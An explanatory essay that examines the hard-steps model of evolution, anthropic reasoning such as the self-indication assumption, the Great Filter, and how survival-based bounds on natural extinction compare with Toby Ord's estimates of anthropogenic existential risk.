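Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), hypotheses gain probability in proportion to the number of observers they imply. If two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, but one implies 10 civilisations and the other 10 billion, SIA makes the second a billion times as likely as the first. Applying SIA to the 2021 model means multiplying the corrected likelihood by the chance that a planet produces intelligence in time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made their correction by dividing by that same chance, so the multiplication undoes it. This leaves the uncorrected column of the first table, where a wait of 5,200 billion years has a very low likelihood. They acknowledge that SIA would greatly undermine their argument.

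They reply that SIA has consequences that are hard to accept. It makes it almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers find, and it favours any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers. These are serious problems, but they do not show that SIA is false, and the paper leaves the question open. The choice of rule makes little difference when we reason about a single species' survival, as in the previous section, but it matters a great deal here because, with enough planets, intelligent life will exist somewhere even if it is extremely rare.

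Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, also challenges Carter's reasoning. If a coin has landed heads three times, that result is now certain, but we still judge whether the coin is fair by how probable three heads were beforehand. Whitmire argues that we should treat life on Earth the same way, which makes it evidence that life starts easily. But we chose the coin before we tossed it, whereas we would have found ourselves on whichever planet produced us. Whitmire also sets the prior probability that life starts easily close to 1, because life would almost certainly arise if starting were easy. This confuses the probability of a hypothesis with the probability of life if the hypothesis is true.

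In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) build on Whitmire's argument and treat humanity as one event counted in the observable universe. They reject expected numbers of civilisations there below 0.051, because the chance of at least one would then be below 5%. This would exclude most of the values that are likely under the three-step model. However, the universe may extend far beyond the part we can observe, in which case civilisations could be much rarer than this and still exist somewhere.

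### Whether there were any hard steps

The calculation also assumes that chance set the pace of evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may have been no hard steps. They accept that the usual candidates look unique and are fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts, but offer other explanations for both.

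A transition may look unique because no evidence of its other occurrences survives. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had existed.

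Early life may also have prevented life from starting again. It could have outcompeted any newcomers, and by adding oxygen to the air it destroyed the chemical conditions in which it had begun. If so, the absence of a second origin is weak evidence of how hard the first one was.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for us, and they point mainly to oxygen. The atmosphere held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history, and reached near-modern levels only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of that history had passed. Humans need at least half the present level, so we could not have lived here much earlier.

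Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. In their oxygen model, vertebrates cannot colonise the land until oxygen rises about 800 million years ago, and intelligence cannot evolve until they have done so, about 340 million years ago. This makes both steps look fast and shifts probability towards fast rates. But over 60% of the probability still falls on rates that give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance, compared with about 75% in the ordinary two-step model. This shows that hard steps are compatible with late oxygen, but it is not evidence that there were any, because the probability on slow rates comes from the prior.

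Oxygen cannot explain the origin of life or the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, because both came before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues therefore have to appeal to other changes, such as cooling oceans. Their account also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If few planets ever build up oxygen, the hard steps would be geological and intelligence would still be rare. They do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and their alternative is best seen as a serious possibility to which the 2021 calculation gives no explicit weight.

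Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step cannot happen because the environment is not ready. He estimates about half a billion years between the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the first great rise in oxygen, and at least a billion between the first eukaryotes and the changes that allowed large animals. With n hard steps, a habitable period L and total delays Δ, the last step arrives on average at

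(nL + Δ)/(n + 1).

If L is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80% of the way through it, the best fit without delays is four steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, it is between two and three, including the origin of humans as the last step. Combining those delays with Graham and colleagues' longest estimate of Earth's future would lower the best fit to between one and two. The number of hard steps is much less certain than the 2021 paper's fixed lists suggest, and each additional step makes the paper's results far more pessimistic.

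Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that astronomers could test for hard steps by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on older Earth-like planets. Many of these planets should have them if there were no hard steps, but almost none should if photosynthesis was a hard step, as Watson suspects. Some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, so he recommends looking for methane alongside it. But finding plentiful oxygen would not show how rare intelligence is. Photosynthesis is not one of the four transitions in the 2021 paper, and eukaryotes or intelligence could still be very rare on oxygen-rich planets.

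### Catastrophes and the spacing of steps

In the basic model, hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, with the kth of n steps falling on average k/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Several early transitions, including the origins of replicating molecules and chromosomes, happened within a few hundred million years, so researchers concluded from this spacing that at most one of them could have been hard.

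In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show that this test can fail. They model six steps, each with an average wait a thousand times longer than the planet's habitable period, and add catastrophes that undo the first two. With about 100 catastrophes in that period, the first three steps occur almost together and the other three are evenly spaced, as if there had been only four steps. On a planet that produces intelligence, life must get through its vulnerable stages before the next catastrophe, so these stages are short however hard the steps are. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, the steps come closer together towards the present, which could fit the last 500 million years on Earth.

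This weakens one of the 2021 paper's tests. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would no longer imply that its origin was easy, because frequent catastrophes could have left only that much time. It also makes the hard-steps model harder to refute, since the model can now fit both evenly spaced and clustered steps.

Frequent catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts could instead explain our late arrival without any hard steps, if they held life back until recently. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall argue against this. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, so they do not explain why eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear in the oceans. The fossil record also does not show land animals repeatedly evolving large brains and then being wiped out.

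### Other planets

Even if our history was very improbable, intelligence might arise elsewhere by an easier route. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought human intelligence was an accident of one lineage among some 50 billion species, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Charles Lineweaver's observation that the fossil record shows no convergence on humanlike intelligence. If evolution depends this much on accident, there is little reason to expect eukaryotes or sex on other planets, and we can learn little about life there from the timing of these steps on Earth. But evolution's dependence on accident hardly makes humanlike intelligence more likely elsewhere. To argue that it is more likely, one would need something like Carl Sagan's reply to Mayr, that many different routes could lead to intelligence and their chances add up, even if each is unlikely.

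Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if much easier routes existed, most intelligent beings would have taken one, and we should expect to have done so too. This assumes that we are typical of intelligent life.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the same assumption to red dwarfs, small stars that can last about a trillion years. A planet that stays habitable 200 times as long as Earth would have about 40,000 times the chance of completing two very slow steps, and over a billion times the chance of completing four. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, almost all intelligent beings would live there. We orbit a different kind of star, so they predict that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Possible causes include stellar flares and one side of the planet always facing the star. If such planets turn out to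 be hospitable, either the steps were easier than the model implies or we are far from typical.

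## What the two results imply for existential risk

In the 2019 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that extinction risks from human activity are probably greater than natural ones. Reaching that conclusion from the bound requires three premises: that the natural extinction rate is below the bound, that human activity has not raised the natural risks, and that the risk from human activity is above the bound. Humanity's long survival supports only the first premise.

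The survival formula is of little use for new dangers, and of almost none for a technology only a few years old. We have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, which counts against yearly extinction rates above 1 in 35 (their relative likelihood is below 1 in 10) but leaves every lower rate open.

### The nuclear example

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore turn to other evidence, and they admit that this part relies far more on speculation. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. They suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction through a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and crops fail. On the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year was

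1/3 × 0.001 = 0.00033, or about 1 in 3,000.

This is more than four times the most conservative bound of 1 in 14,000, and more than 250 times the bound of 1 in 870,000 based on the genus *Homo*.

But the calculation compares the worst year of the nuclear age with an average over 200,000 years. If 1962 was the only such crisis in 80 years, the average risk was about 4 in a million per year, or 1 in 240,000. That is below both bounds from the 200,000-year record, about level with the 1 in 10 bound from the Neanderthal split, and clearly above only the *Homo* bound, which is the least reliable. Other crises would raise the average, but it also depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%, which would have to be nearly 0.3% for the average to exceed 1 in 87,000 and about 1.7% for it to exceed 1 in 14,000. Toby Ord, a co-author of the paper, has since said that no known scientific pathway leads from all-out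 war with current arsenals to human extinction (*The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from 2024).

The example works better with a realistic estimate of natural risk than with the upper bound. If our species is likely to last about as long as other hominins did, the natural rate is nearer 1 in a million per year, and the nuclear average is about four times that. Anthropogenic risk can therefore exceed natural risk even if it is no higher than 1 in 87,000 per year. However, this comparison relies on the lifespans of other species, which are a less direct guide to our risk than our own survival.

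Their climate example is outdated. They cite a rough estimate of a 1% chance that the planet warms by 20°C. According to Ord, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers it 95% likely that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 5°C of warming. Even at 5°C per doubling, 20°C of warming would take four doublings, or sixteen times the pre-industrial concentration.

The bound gives no figure for the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention artificial general intelligence only as a possible danger in future centuries, alongside biotechnology, and ask readers to be cautious before dismissing it.

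### Pandemics and modern travel

The premise that human activity has not raised natural risks is weakest for disease. An infection that could once have wiped out only a local population can now travel much further. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite David Manheim's 2018 critique of natural pandemic estimates for this objection. The survival of small, scattered bands of people is poor evidence that a connected world would survive the same pathogens. The premise has a similar problem with asteroids, because a government could mistake a minor impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

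Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the bound still limits how much of the risk is natural. Suppose natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year. The natural baseline was at most 1 in 14,000, so modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if we use the *Homo* bound. Those conditions would then account for at least 93% of the present risk. In general, if the total risk is k times the bound, human activity accounts for at least 1 − 1/k of it.

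The arithmetic is right, but it only affects how the risk is classified. It gives no reason to think that the risk is small, and a health ministry trying to stop a bat virus has little use for knowing whether to attribute the outbreak to bats or to air travel.

Engineered pathogens are plainly anthropogenic, but the bound must also be compared with a separate estimate of their risk. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) took an earlier estimate that accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research in other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. For extinction risk from this source to exceed 1 in 87,000 per year, between 1 in 700 and 1 in 14 of these pandemics would have to kill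 everyone, depending on how often they occur. No record exists for estimating that fraction.

### Ord's estimates

Ord used the bound in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimates the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. He explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72*. At a natural risk of 1% per century, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 540 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. He said the record shows that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The record doesn't support so firm a claim, because at exactly that rate we would still have had a 37% chance of lasting this long. The 2019 paper's bound is 1 in 870 per century, the rate at which that chance falls to 1 in 10. The table compares some of Ord's estimates with this bound.

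| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Multiple of the 1 in 870 bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 87 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 29 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |

Ord's estimates exceed the bound only for AI and engineered pandemics, the risks with the least history. The comparison is also inexact, because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the bound covers only extinction. This difference matters most for AI, because humanity could lose control of its future without going extinct. Ord reaches his estimate of 1 in 10 by giving a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if we do, a 20% chance that we lose control of our future.

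Ord does not think the survival record shows that anthropogenic risk is high. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone might start out worried about both asteroids and new technology. Two thousand centuries of survival should reduce the worry about asteroids, but nothing comparable reduces the worry about technology. He allows that our survival may be slightly reassuring about new risks if we survived because we are resilient, but we may have survived only because large disasters are rare.

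He also excludes pandemics from the natural risks because modern life may have made them worse. Yet his figure for natural pandemics relies on the survival argument. He assumes that travel has made us more vulnerable, that medicine and our wider spread across the world have made us less so, and that these effects roughly balance. This is a judgement about the modern world that we cannot check against the fossil record. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* gives a range of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 per century for existential risk from natural pandemics, with a warning that the methods behind such figures have serious limitations.

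In 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were on a lower path and the worst warming estimates had become less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He considered the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. One of his more hopeful points about AI was that language models are not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so.

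Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, since he means them to show only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this warning and adds that people could still anchor on the figures too strongly. Other estimates offer limited support. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. Attendees of such a conference are hardly a neutral sample. Still, Ord's figure for AI is 87 times the bound, so the ranking can hold even if the individual numbers are far off.

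### The Great Filter

The 2021 result is relevant to our future because of the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a civilisation that spreads through space. Mills and colleagues explain that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years. The galaxy is roughly 100 times that old, yet we see no sign that anyone has come. Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to the colonisation of space and argued that at least one must be extremely hard. We have completed every step except colonisation.

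Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets and one in a million produces a civilisation like ours. If none of those 100,000 civilisations has spread, something nearly always stops them, and we should expect it to stop us. But if only one planet in a trillion produces such a civilisation, we would expect the rest of the galaxy to be empty whatever happens to civilisations later, so its emptiness would not be evidence that we will be stopped. The three-step model in the 2021 paper gives a probability of about 94% that the chance per planet is lower than one in a trillion.

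If Mills and colleagues are right that there may have been no hard steps, this reassurance weakens but does not vanish, since suitable planets might themselves be rare. A filter ahead of us also would not have to be extinction. Interstellar colonies might always fail, or an older civilisation might suppress newcomers. At the 2019 bound on natural extinction of 1 in 87,000 per year, a species has an 89% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If other civilisations face similar natural hazards, those hazards cannot stop nearly all of them, so a late filter would have to involve technology, the difficulty of space travel or a lack of interest in it.

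In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues defend an early filter, arguing that the genetic code and symbolic language were exceptionally hard to evolve because each needed a code and something to interpret it at the same time. Cells, for example, read their genes using molecular machinery that is built from instructions in those genes. We have already passed both thresholds, so this would restore the reassurance. However, they present it as a conjecture, and explaining why a step is difficult does not tell us whether it takes a million years or a trillion.

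Our failure to detect other civilisations may also be weaker evidence than the argument assumes. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled the chance that we would have received a signal during our 65 years or so of listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%, and it was below 6% if planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce a civilisation capable of interstellar communication. If the chance was that low, silence is hardly evidence at all. But the model covers only signals from nearby stars. It does not explain why nobody has colonised the galaxy, which is harder to account for than silence if civilisations are common and tend to spread.

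Even if we were certain that the filter is behind us, the risks we estimate directly would be no lower. Suppose the evidence about weapons and laboratories suggests a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. A filter ahead of us would be a reason to raise that estimate. With the filter behind us, the estimate would stay at 10%, because the universe would look equally empty whether or not its only civilisation was about to destroy itself.

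### The effect of SIA on both results

The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the correction for observation selection in both papers. In the 2019 paper, this restores the original bounds, so the looser bound of 1 in 51,000 returns to 1 in 87,000. In the 2021 paper, it removes most of the evidence that intelligent life is extremely rare.

It is therefore inconsistent to use SIA to defend the tighter bound and then drop it when arguing that we are alone. The bound is the more robust of the two results because it depends much less on whether one accepts SIA.

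Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA also implies that the Great Filter lies ahead of us. Suppose only one planet in a billion ever produces a civilisation that spreads. If the filter is early, one planet in a billion reaches our stage and all of those civilisations spread. If it is late, one planet in ten reaches our stage, but only one in 100 million of those civilisations spreads. Both possibilities explain equally well why we see no other civilisations. But the late filter implies 100 million times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA favours it by that factor.

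The reasoning is valid if one accepts SIA and assumes that the sky is as empty of civilisations as it looks. Its weakness is that a factor of 100 million can overwhelm almost any evidence about how civilisations fare, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues distrust SIA. It also favours all late filters equally, including those in which civilisations survive for millions of years without spreading to other stars.

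### Rarity and the long-term future

The rarity of intelligent life seems to strengthen the case for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things we can do now. Human extinction would be a catastrophe for us even in a universe with many civilisations, but if we are alone, it could also end intelligence in the observable universe.

If humans went extinct, intelligent life might not evolve again on Earth either. Other animals could survive, so evolution might have to repeat only the last step, the evolution of intelligence. With about a billion habitable years left, the chance of that happening is 18% if the step takes 5.2 billion years on average, and 2% if it takes 52 billion. These odds apply only if intelligence itself was a hard step. If the hard part was the origin of life or of complex cells, another intelligent species might evolve fairly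 soon.

How much these results matter depends on ethics as well as biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and that the case for spending money on natural risks depends on how much we value those generations. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will not think extinction is worse because we are alone. Rarity also does not show that the future would be good, and if the future contained more suffering than happiness, being alone would hardly be a reason to spread.

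Robin Hanson and three co-authors raised a different difficulty in 2021 with a model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and transform the regions they occupy. Such civilisations could be very rare and still eventually fill most of the universe. We would see few or none of them now, because light from a fast-expanding civilisation arrives only shortly before the civilisation does. The model uses hard steps, so it is compatible with intelligence being very unlikely on any one planet. If the model is right and we went extinct, other civilisations would take the space that our descendants might have used, and the loss would depend on how much better or worse they used it. This argument is weaker if the chance of intelligence per planet is below 1 in 10²⁴, as Bonsall and his co-authors considered likely in their own 2021 paper, since the nearest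 rivals might then be too far away ever to reach us.

The longtermist argument also depends on a long future, which high anthropogenic risk makes less likely. If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century forever, humanity could expect to last about six centuries, and adding one percentage point to our chance of surviving this century would gain only about six years on average. If the risk later fell to 1 in 870 per century, the same improvement would gain about 870 years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period of high risk cannot last many centuries, because we will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. The 2019 bound supports the hope that natural risks are low enough for a long future after that, but it gives no reason to expect that we will reduce the risks we create ourselves.
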